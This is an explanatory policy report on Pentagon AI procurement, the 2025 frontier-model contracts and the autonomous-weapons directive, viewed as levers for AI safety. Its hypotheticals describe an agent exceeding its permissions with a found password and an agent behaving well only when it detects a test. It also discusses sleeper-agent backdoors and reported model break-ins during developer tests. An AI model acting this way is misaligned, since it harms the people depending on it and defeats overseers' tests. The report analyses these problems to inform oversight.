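# Defense procurement and military testing as levers on frontier AI safety

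## How does the Pentagon buy and test AI?

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, buys access to general-purpose AI from the companies that build it. The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are all frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the Pentagon wants these models for administration, intelligence work, weapons development, and command and control.

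A large customer can change how its suppliers work. The Pentagon already requires its suppliers to protect sensitive data and report security breaches, and some people who worry about AI want it to require safety research and testing too. Others expect the Pentagon to push suppliers in the opposite direction by paying only for what a mission needs. Whether either happens depends on how the Pentagon writes contracts, pays suppliers and checks what it buys.

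### Ordinary contracts

Most terms of an ordinary Pentagon contract are written before negotiations start. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchases across the federal government, and the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds rules and clauses for the Pentagon. In *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019), the Congressional Research Service put Pentagon purchases at more than $300 billion a year, most of them made under these two regulations and the statutes behind them.

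Typically, a contracting officer publishes a solicitation, companies send proposals, and officials score them against criteria announced in advance. A losing bidder who thinks the officials broke the rules can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is Congress's auditor, or to the Court of Federal Claims. The officer includes in the contract the standard clauses that procurement rules require for that type of purchase.

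Under most such contracts, the government can order changes within the general scope of the work on its own authority and settle the price afterwards. The standard clause for commercial products is the only changes clause in the FAR that doesn't give the government this power, as the Public Contracting Institute points out in *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024). It requires both sides to agree to changes in writing. This matters for AI because a model that a company also sells to the public will often count as a commercial product.

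The government can end a contract for its own convenience, without any fault by the supplier, or for default if the supplier fails to perform. For commercial products, the Federal Acquisition Regulation uses the term "for cause" instead of "for default". Suppliers recover different amounts in the two cases. A commercial supplier whose contract is ended for convenience gets the share of the price that matches its finished work, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If the government wrongly declares a default, the termination typically becomes one for convenience, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (2015).

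Procurement clauses are still changing in 2026. In December 2025, *DoW Rollout of RFO Class Deviations* (2025) announced the Department of War's first 31 "class deviations", which are temporary, department-wide departures from the codified FAR and DFARS. A fourth batch took effect on March 16, 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *News* page, and the department has asked industry to comment on the permanent rules that are to follow.

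### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is a legally binding contract that falls outside most of the procurement system just described. NASA first used these agreements after 1958, and Congress gave the Pentagon a version in 1989. The aim was to attract companies unwilling to accept federal accounting rules and paperwork. The agreements can cover research, prototypes, or production that follows a successful prototype.

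The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* counts "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" as a prototype, so an existing AI model that the military tries out on its own work can qualify. The project must also meet one of four conditions, usually that a "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part. That means a company that has had no Pentagon contract under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year. Large companies can qualify. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) lists Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in obligations over four years.

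To award an other transaction agreement, officials can describe a problem without prescribing a solution and ask for short white papers. They then invite full proposals from the companies whose papers they like and negotiate the terms, starting from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". They must use competition as far as practicable. One common format is the commercial solutions opening, a call for innovative proposals that can lead to such an agreement, according to *NDAA* (2026), Nextgov's account of the latest National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law. A senior contracting official must justify any prototype agreement above $100 million in writing, and Congress gets 30 days' notice of any above $500 million.

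The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) gives a good example of the whole process, from prototype to production. Air Force planners scheduled aerial refuelling by hand on a whiteboard until a first web application replaced it, saving about $200,000 of fuel a day. An Army contracting office then took 129 days to go from a proposal to a signed prototype agreement for more such software. After four applications worked, the Air Force awarded a production agreement in 2018. The law allowed it to skip a new competition because the company had won the prototype agreement competitively and completed the work successfully.

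The parties to such an agreement set their own terms for changing or ending it. The Pentagon advises its officials to decide at the outset whether the government may alter terms alone and, if so, whether the company gets compensation. The parties also have to specify who may quit, on what notice, and what the government then owes. A company can ask for the right to leave, for instance if the technology turns out to have less commercial value than it expected, a right that ordinary contracts do not normally give suppliers. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so there is no statutory process for disagreements and the parties need to design one.

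The list of rules that fall away is long. DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), training material from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, includes:

- the FAR and DFARS, with their standard clauses on changes, on termination and on passing duties down to subcontractors
- the Competition in Contracting Act and the normal protest process (GAO and the courts still hear some challenges)
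- the rules on certified cost data and cost accounting
- the usual rules on patents from federally funded work

Companies remain subject to criminal law on false claims, civil rights law, environmental law and export controls. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, also lists procurement ethics and the law on spending public money, and warns that these agreements are not "anything goes" instruments. Rules on classified information apply to any work that involves it. Agreements worth more than $5 million generally give the head of GAO access to the company's records, with exceptions for companies that have little history of government audits.

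Officials may still add any of the missing duties to an other transaction agreement, but they have to write them in themselves, and the company can object. A contract under the DFARS would have included them from the start.

The Pentagon obligated $1.8 billion through other transactions in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use them by default for programs on its software track. They are less dominant once mass production starts. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, officials planned to move ten to standard contracts, partly to see more of the contractors' costs. Standard contracts are also becoming more like other transactions. According to Nextgov, the new defense policy law sharply cuts the number of standard contracts subject to the cost accounting standards.

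### Ceilings and obligated amounts

Press releases about defense contracts usually give the ceiling, which is the most the contract may pay. The obligated amount is the sum the government has legally committed so far.

Suppose the Army signs a two-year agreement, with a ceiling of $50 million, for an AI agent that plans supply convoys. (An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, as well as answering questions.) At signing, the Army obligates $1 million for a trial at one base. The trial goes well, and six months later the Army adds $9 million, but then budgets tighten and it adds nothing more. The government has committed only $10 million of the $50 million the company announced. The gap can be much wider early on. OpenAI's 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million, with just under $2 million obligated at signing, as Breaking Defense reported in *'OpenAI For Government'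 launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*.

### Who tests, and for what

Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for checking a system, and it has a developmental and an operational part. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. The program office buying it runs these tests, usually with the contractor, to find faults and check whether the design meets its specification.

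In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under conditions as close to real service as testers can arrange. Each military service has its own operational test agency, separate from the program offices. Above these agencies is the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It buys nothing itself, but approves test plans for the programs it oversees, judges the results, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. For major weapons programs, the contractor's employees may help run the operational test only in jobs they would also do in the field. Toh and Ayoub count 268 weapons systems under the office's oversight and report that Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support.

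Operational testers report on three qualities, which cases from Toh and Ayoub illustrate. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which typical users can accomplish the mission with the system in a realistic setting and against a realistic enemy. Some AI-powered drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine fell short because they struggled to fly as far as advertised. Operational suitability is whether troops can keep and use the system in the field, which means it must run without constant breakdowns, fit with other equipment, and be safe and tolerable for its operators. The Army's augmented-reality headset did poorly on suitability. Congressman Robert Wittman told a 2023 hearing that most soldiers who used it reported at least one physical impairment. Survivability is the ability to avoid or withstand attack, including electronic and cyber attack, and still do the job. The drones in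 Ukraine also had trouble with survivability because jamming disrupted their software.

The amount of formal review a system gets depends mainly on its acquisition pathway, the set of procedures the program office picks. A big weapons program goes through more structured reviews than software does. The Pentagon treats the choice of pathway as separate from the choice of contract type, so using an other transaction agreement does not by itself exempt a system from testing.

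The Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to merge several AI efforts and supply the military services with expertise and infrastructure. CDAO has both bought and assessed AI. It made the 2025 awards, and its Task Force Lima studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing its use, with extensive precautions, in December 2024.

### Alignment, reliability and mission assurance

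People use "safe" and "reliable" loosely about AI, but in a contract the choice of word can affect what the supplier has to do. The convoy-planning agent illustrates how the two terms differ.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its specified task correctly under stated conditions. Say the specification calls for every convoy to arrive by 06:00. The agent plans 200 convoys and 188 arrive in time. That makes it 94% reliable on this measure, and the twelve late convoys are a reliability problem. (Military testers normally count reliability as part of suitability, and often have equipment breakdowns in mind.)

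Alignment means that a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it is unobserved or in a new situation. The word also refers to research aimed at achieving this. Suppose the company updates the agent and all 200 convoys now arrive on time. Someone reading the logs then finds that on nine nights the agent used a dispatcher's password, found in a shared folder, to take trucks that a field hospital had reserved. The agent achieved its perfect punctuality score by doing something that nobody had authorized and its users would have forbidden.

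If the specification had included a line about staying within permissions, the theft of trucks would count as an ordinary reliability failure. Adding such lines works for misdeeds that someone has thought of, but gives no assurance about those nobody listed.

In a worse case, the agent could keep to its permissions in every exercise because fictitious unit names or some other clue let it tell an exercise from real work, and then take the trucks after deployment. Its test record would show no problems with punctuality or permissions, and more exercises of the same kind would only add more clean results.

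Mission assurance is confidence that a system will do what a military mission needs, when needed, despite faults and attack. Anything that helps the convoys get through counts toward it, including spare radios and people. An aligned and reliable agent adds little mission assurance if an enemy can cut its data link and nobody else knows how to plan a convoy. Three experienced planners who check every schedule can provide plenty of it, even with the 94% agent. A commander who looks only at arrival times might be satisfied with the agent that takes trucks until the hospital needs trucks to move.

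### Where a buyer can attach a safety demand

The Pentagon adopted Responsible AI Principles in 2020. They are not legally binding in themselves, but Toh and Ayoub note that the department can turn them into requirements through directives or contracts. A buyer can put a safety demand in any of five places.

1. Eligibility to bid. A company has to meet some conditions before it can win anything. It must register in the government's award database, for example, and comply with a ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. A safety condition at this point would be something the company must show before officials consider its offer.

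2. Deliverables. These are the things a company must hand over, such as software, technical data and reports. A buyer could add the results of the developer's own safety tests to the list. Many other transaction agreements pay by milestone, so a report can be a milestone with money attached.

3. Acceptance tests. The government checks the product before it accepts it or moves on to production. In a prototype agreement, only a successfully completed project can lead to production without a new competition, so the definition of success carries weight. Setting clear success criteria beforehand is a best practice and not a requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) points out.

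4. Continuing duties, such as incident reports. These last as long as the contract does, or longer. The DFARS has long required contractors to report cyber incidents that affect defense information within 72 hours, and Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* (2026) describes how the Pentagon has rearranged its cybersecurity clauses. A similar duty for AI could cover a model that exceeds its permissions. In an other transaction agreement, officials would have to write it in.

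5. Separately funded research. The Pentagon can pay for safety research under its own agreement, whether or not it buys the developer's model. In research agreements the government normally aims to pay no more than half. One DARPA program in microelectronics works this way: the agency and industry split the cost of seven university-led research centers over five years.

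## What did the 2025 contracts with four AI companies require?

CDAO made its award to OpenAI in June 2025 and its awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. The official notices describe each as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million. A fixed-amount agreement pays a set price for agreed work rather than reimbursing the company's costs. Because no standard DFARS clauses apply by default, the text of the agreements matters more than it would in an ordinary purchase.

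### The sums

At signing, the Pentagon committed about 1% of the four contracts' combined $800 million ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation of $1,999,998 to each of Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase must be the company through which xAI took its award, since CDAO named xAI as the other winner that day. OpenAI had received the same amount in June, bringing the total to $7,999,992. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the total reaches $800 million only if CDAO exercises every option on all four contracts.

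Later public records show almost no growth in the awards' value. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a web copy of the federal record for OpenAI's award, shows that by March 31, 2026, amendments had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the award's value by one dollar. The records for Anthropic, in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, and for xAI, in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, date from August 2025. They list about $2 million for each award and an end date in July 2027, a year later than the official notices had estimated. All three records also put the award's potential value at about $2 million, so the $200 million figure appears only in the text of the announcement.

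More payments may have followed, but they would be hard to find. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, because they fall outside the FAR. In February 2026, the database that did list them began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. Poulson also found that OpenAI's largest federal payout had come from a separate $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare command.

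### What the two sides said they were buying and selling

CDAO announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" (chains of tasks that AI agents carry out) "across a variety of mission areas", which it did not specify. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense in June that OpenAI's agents would go beyond the language models the Pentagon already had. The full July release, which Intelligence Community News reprinted in *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, adds a second aim, which is for the companies to better understand national security needs.

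The companies described the work in milder terms than the official notices, which used the phrase "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI mentioned health care for service members and their families, program and acquisition data, and cyber defense, according to insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025). An OpenAI official said at the time that every use had to comply with company policies prohibiting the development or use of weapons. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) listed cloud computing, Google's AI chips and its software for building agents. xAI launched government products to coincide with its award, including custom models and engineers who would work alongside the customer, according to GovConWire.

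Of the four companies, only Anthropic included work on risk in its description. It promised to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data (train them further on it), exchange performance data and operational feedback, and help anticipate "adversarial uses of AI". It later became clear that CDAO had ordered a task corresponding to the last item from all four companies.

### What the released documents contain

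More of the terms became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

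The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". CDAO hoped the collaboration would lead to repeated refinement of the models for uses including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. These goals concern the models' capabilities. A developer could advance them by making a model more accurate at reading satellite reports. That would not be alignment work, though it might well be reliability work.

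All four agreements include a section on information sharing. The Pentagon may give the companies briefings on missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) for military uses. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, comments on its AI strategy, and briefings on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

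Access to the Pentagon's benchmarks could directly improve reliability. If a developer can see how logisticians grade a supply plan, it can find the model's mistakes and correct them through training. But the same access spoils the benchmark as a test, because a model that has practised on those tasks may score well without being much better at planning supplies. CDAO would have to withhold some tasks from developers. It is unclear from The Intercept's reporting whether it does.

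The agreements also called for Google to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" deployment, and for engineers and policy experts from all four companies to take part in tabletop exercises with the Pentagon. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario and decide what they would do at each step. The model itself may not be running. Such an exercise could show that officers have no plan for what to do if the convoy-planning agent fails, which is valuable for mission assurance, but it yields little evidence about how the agent behaves.

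The final text of P00003, an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version with a deliverable called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The outlet had requested only final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days later that it wasn't the final text. OpenAI says it had rejected one phrase, asking for "minimal refusal rates", and that the Pentagon removed it. A separate page signed by both parties, dated February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003. The Pentagon's lawyer promised to provide the correct version but didn't say when.

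The dispute doesn't affect the terms that The Intercept found in all four agreements, but the fullest public description of any testing task comes from a text that both parties now disown. Under that text, the models were to be tested and refined for "national security problem sets", which it didn't explain.

### Where the tasks fall

Nearly all the contract terms that The Intercept and the companies have described are deliverables or forms of continuing cooperation, two of the five places where a buyer can attach a safety demand. The table includes two items from the amendment that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026 to put its models on classified networks.

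| Task or term | Where it attaches | Safety work it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and refinement of models | Deliverable | Reliability, if engineers measure and fix errors on military tasks |
| "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" (OpenAI) | Deliverable, perhaps also an acceptance test | Alignment or reliability, depending on what the tests cover |
| "Risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" | Deliverable | Alignment, if the forecasts cover models that act against their users' intentions |
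| Tabletop exercises | Deliverable | Mostly mission assurance |
| Google's seminars on responsible AI | Deliverable | More careful use by staff, with no change to the model |
| Company briefings on model performance | Deliverable and continuing exchange | Reliability, if the briefings include failures |
| Pentagon benchmarks for the companies | Continuing exchange | Reliability on military tasks |
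| OpenAI engineers embedded with military users | Continuing duty | Reliability, if they trace faults and report them |
| "System Oversight" (OpenAI) | Probably a continuing duty | Unknown, because the government redacted the whole section |

No public information shows that companies had to meet a safety condition to be eligible. CDAO's announcement praised frontier companies for addressing the technology's risks as well as its benefits, but that doesn't show they were required to do so. DefenseScoop asked CDAO how it had checked the models before making the awards, as reported in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate.

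Testing after the award can be reasonable, because a prototype is meant to show whether something works and a developer has little reason to open its systems to a buyer who has promised nothing. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, accepts that some experimental projects might not need formal tests. She told DefenseScoop that these projects did, because the Pentagon had announced them as a response to "critical national security challenges", and that proper assessments take much longer than the pace of the awards allowed.

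She also argued that an experiment can do damage before anyone relies on its results. If engineers fine-tune a model on military data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data by studying the model's answers. Someone who tampered with the training data might also have planted a "sleeper agent", a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. A trial without the trigger would look normal. The trials soon led to real use. The Intercept reports that the 2025 prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now running across the Pentagon's classified networks.

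A demand would have the most force in an acceptance test, since the government could refuse a model that failed. The public accounts give no pass mark or list of behaviors that would count as failure. It is also unclear how much the government could test on its own. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's forerunner, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop he wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. He said the government could do far more with the weights than with ordinary access. For example, testers could examine what happens inside the model as it works, as well as read its answers. Anthropic said it doesn't share its weights, and the other three companies didn't respond.

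No separately funded alignment research has come to light. The Pentagon paid for the awards from its research, development, test and evaluation budget, but that budget also covers ordinary prototype work, so the funding source doesn't show that anyone was paid to study alignment.

### Asking developers to forecast their own risks

The requirement for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" is the closest to alignment of the terms made public so far. The companies had to predict the problems and dangers their products might cause. According to the contracts, the Pentagon asked these companies because frontier developers "have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can see which technical developments are coming. The Pentagon hoped they would help it understand the risks of the next models or features, "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks".

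How much this has to do with alignment depends on which risks a company picks. Suppose the developer of the convoy-planning agent is about to release a new version. It could warn the Army that in internal trials the new agent kept trying after its permissions ran out, and once used a password it had found in a file. The Army could hardly get this information about alignment from anyone else, and could respond by clearing passwords from its shared folders or delaying the upgrade. But the company might instead run a workshop on how foreign spies could use AI to write convincing emails. That topic is also sensible and fits the words "threat ideation" just as well, but it has no bearing on whether the agent stays within its permissions.

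Anthropic's public summary seems to refer to the workshop, since it links the company's forecasting skills to adversarial uses of AI. The wording that The Intercept quotes requires the companies to give the Pentagon predictions, but does not require them to fix the problems they predict or hold back a model because of them.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the whole arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests, and she questions whether developers with that record are fit to help build guardrails. She also finds the forecasts they have published so far short on evidence, and thinks they focus too much on speculative "existential" risks and on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Her most basic objection is that a company judging the risks of its own product has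 a conflict of interest. She considers it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let a company settle questions of life and death when its product may be used in war. She wants independent assessments instead.

A developer that forecasts serious trouble with its next model gives its customer a reason not to buy it, and a $200 million contract ceiling makes this conflict of interest worse. The customer also doesn't know which results the developer left out.

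Her complaint about existential risks is more debatable. Talk of an arms race clearly helps sell AI to the military. It's less obvious that a company gains by telling a general that its own product could escape human control, although this can make the product sound powerful. People who worry about misaligned AI would say this is the forecast the Pentagon most needs to hear, provided it comes with test results.

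The contracts' argument is a better case for having developers disclose what they know than for letting them decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer knows about unreleased models and private tests that an outside assessor doesn't. The break-ins that Khlaaf cites happened during tests of the companies' models, so a rule that kept developers out of risk forecasting could deprive the Pentagon of its earliest warnings. Shanahan described a division of labor that would meet most of the objection, in which the companies share their internal tests and benchmarks and the government can run its own tests. The known terms include something like the sharing requirement. Any provision for government testing would have to be in the parts of the contracts that outsiders haven't seen, or in another agreement.

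### What the redactions hide

As the project grew, CDAO added deliverables to the contracts. The government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In the February 27 amendment, it removed all the text under the headings on testing, evaluation and refinement and on "System Oversight", leaving only the headings legible. OpenAI has said that cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop" under that agreement. The hidden sections might cover this, but the visible text is not enough to confirm it.

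The testing and oversight sections would matter most for judging whether the Pentagon is paying for safety. The testing section could require OpenAI to look for unauthorized behavior and report every case, or it could just as easily be a plan to make the models summarize intelligence faster. The oversight section might let OpenAI see how the military uses its models, let the military monitor the models, or do neither.

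The Intercept found no oversight section in any of the documents on Google or xAI. These two companies did not necessarily accept less oversight than OpenAI did, since the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks. OpenAI's original 2025 terms may also have lacked an oversight section.

Some members of Congress also lack information about the contracts. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse of AI tools. By then the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, to put AI on classified systems. The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of every company in its lawsuit except OpenAI.

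## Does the directive on autonomous weapons reach a general-purpose AI model?

The Pentagon also has standing rules that apply whatever a contract contains. People arguing about military AI most often cite Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that its core had not changed. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in March 2026 that it does not ban them, contrary to a number of news reports.

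Those conditions can apply to a general-purpose AI model, but only once someone makes it part of a weapon system. Even then, the military has to meet them, and the directive itself places no duties on the model's developer.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition depends on what the operator does, so even old technology can meet it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. A weapon that can attack without the operator's input still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it.

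A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may find targets, track them, rank them and time the shot, as long as a person decides what to hit. A specific target group must be discrete, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a type of tank does not.

The definition depends on intended use, so a drone that can pick its own targets can still count as semi-autonomous. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive says an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Switching such a weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous use might take little more than a new setting or order. The directive makes commanders responsible for preventing that switch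 unless they have the necessary approval.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the US government called the term flexible in a 2018 paper because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The Congressional Research Service explains human judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and this doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a drone to attack radars along one stretch of coast for an hour could satisfy the rule without seeing any of its targets.

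### What the military has to test

Every weapon the directive covers must go through developmental and operational testing, whichever acquisition pathway the program office picks. It must also go through verification, which normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it meets its users' needs.

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts. If a drone recognizes tanks by their outline, testers should expect the enemy to cover real tanks with netting and put plywood ones in a field. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator.

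Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this phrase narrowly as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage.

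For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust according to its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. If the developer of a language model keeps the weights, only the developer may be able to reprogram it. A program office would then need a contract that obliges the developer to retrain the model at short notice.

After the first operational test, the military has to check that changes to the system have not degraded critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service reads this as including changes that result from machine learning. The operational test office can also require separate tests for each new "operating state". That works well for a drone whose software switches between searching, tracking, attacking and returning home. A language model has no such short list of states, because a change in its training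 can alter its answers to any number of orders. If the developer releases a new version every two months, the program office has to decide how much to retest each time, or keep using an old version.

### The senior review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a chosen area for an hour and attacks any armored vehicle it recognizes. "Any armored vehicle" is a class of targets, so the drone is autonomous. The drone needs the ordinary tests and approval from senior officials at two points.

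1. The program office works out whether the review applies. If the office concludes that its weapon is exempt, Pentagon guidance is supposed to make it document the reasons.

2. Before formal development, three officials must approve the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

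3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The officials now look for results, including tests under realistic conditions and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behavior. They also check operator training, a system for monitoring the drone in use, and a completed legal review.

4. If the Army later changes the drone's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings so much that the old approval no longer covers it, the drone needs both approvals again.

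"Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, but not tests, exercises or experiments. Using an other transaction agreement therefore doesn't avoid the second approval if troops take the drone on real missions.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles
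- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment (a radio jammer might be an example)

Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the review and its checks, but not the directive's separate section on testing. So the drone would still need realistic tests, but no senior official would have to confirm that they had taken place. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

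Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress now receives a yearly report, required until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers.

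### Four uses of a language model

The 2023 text still excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", unarmed platforms and every system that isn't a weapon system. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. As a Pentagon directive, it does not bind the CIA. Human Rights Watch criticized this because the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones.

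The directive assigns duties within the Pentagon to under secretaries, the military services, the operational test office, CDAO and commanders, but none to suppliers. Four hypothetical products built on the same general-purpose model illustrate what this means for a frontier developer.

The first product turns spoken orders into commands for a swarm of armed drones. An officer says, "Destroy the three tanks by the bridge," and the model converts this into coordinates, target descriptions and permissions for each drone. The model is part of the weapon's software, so the program office has to test it along with the drones. The swarm is exempt from senior review if officers always choose the targets. If an officer can also order the swarm to destroy the armor in a valley and the drones then choose what to hit, the swarm needs approval.

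A translation error could erase this distinction. If the model turns "the three tanks by the bridge" into "any tank within 500 meters of the bridge", the drones might destroy something the officer never selected. Just Security describes a problem that arises even when the translation is perfect. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks.

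The program office has to arrange tests of the swarm, which should cover both problems as well as unclear speech and contradictory orders. The office will probably want the developer's help, because the developer knows how it trained the model and what changed in the last update. The directive gives the office no right to that help, so the office has to require it in the contract, for example as a deliverable or a continuing duty to report changes.

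The second product ranks possible targets for a human. The directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritize targets and present them to an operator. If the model is part of an artillery system's fire controls, the program office must test it but doesn't need senior approval. If the model runs on an intelligence platform at headquarters, the office could argue that the platform is not a weapon system, in which case none of the directive's duties would apply, even if the commander picked every target from the model's list.

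*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the force. It therefore proposes that any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon system, whether or not it is inside a munition.

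This would certainly cover a command program that sends drones to attack on its own. It's less clear that it would cover the ranking model, because a human still chooses from the list. CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", a much wider test. That test could include the ranking model, and perhaps even an agent that decides which battery gets ammunition. A rule that broad would need a way to separate software that shapes a decision to attack from software that only helps an army function.

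The human-judgment rule doesn't do much to check the ranking model either. The directive requires training in the system's limits and an interface that trained operators can easily understand, but it sets no minimum time for looking at a target. An operator who approves 40 targets an hour may be weighing each one or just clicking through the list, and if the model has left out a better target, the operator may never know.

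The third product is a cyber agent that breaks into enemy networks. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it requires no tests or senior review for this agent, even if the agent's job is to shut down a power station. The directive's sections on cybersecurity are about protecting weapons from attack. Other military rules and the law of war still apply to cyber operations. But the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from their own tests suggest that loss of control is already a practical problem in this excluded use.

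The fourth is an office assistant that summarizes emails, drafts memos and searches acquisition records. It isn't a weapon system, so neither the program office nor the developer has any duties under the directive. The same is true of the convoy-planning agent and the uses OpenAI described when it won its 2025 award.

### How much of this is alignment?

For models that do end up in weapons, several of the directive's requirements resemble problems that alignment researchers work on, though each requirement leaves out a good deal. The last requirement in the table comes from the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive includes.

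| Demand | Alignment problem it resembles | Limit |
|---|---|---|
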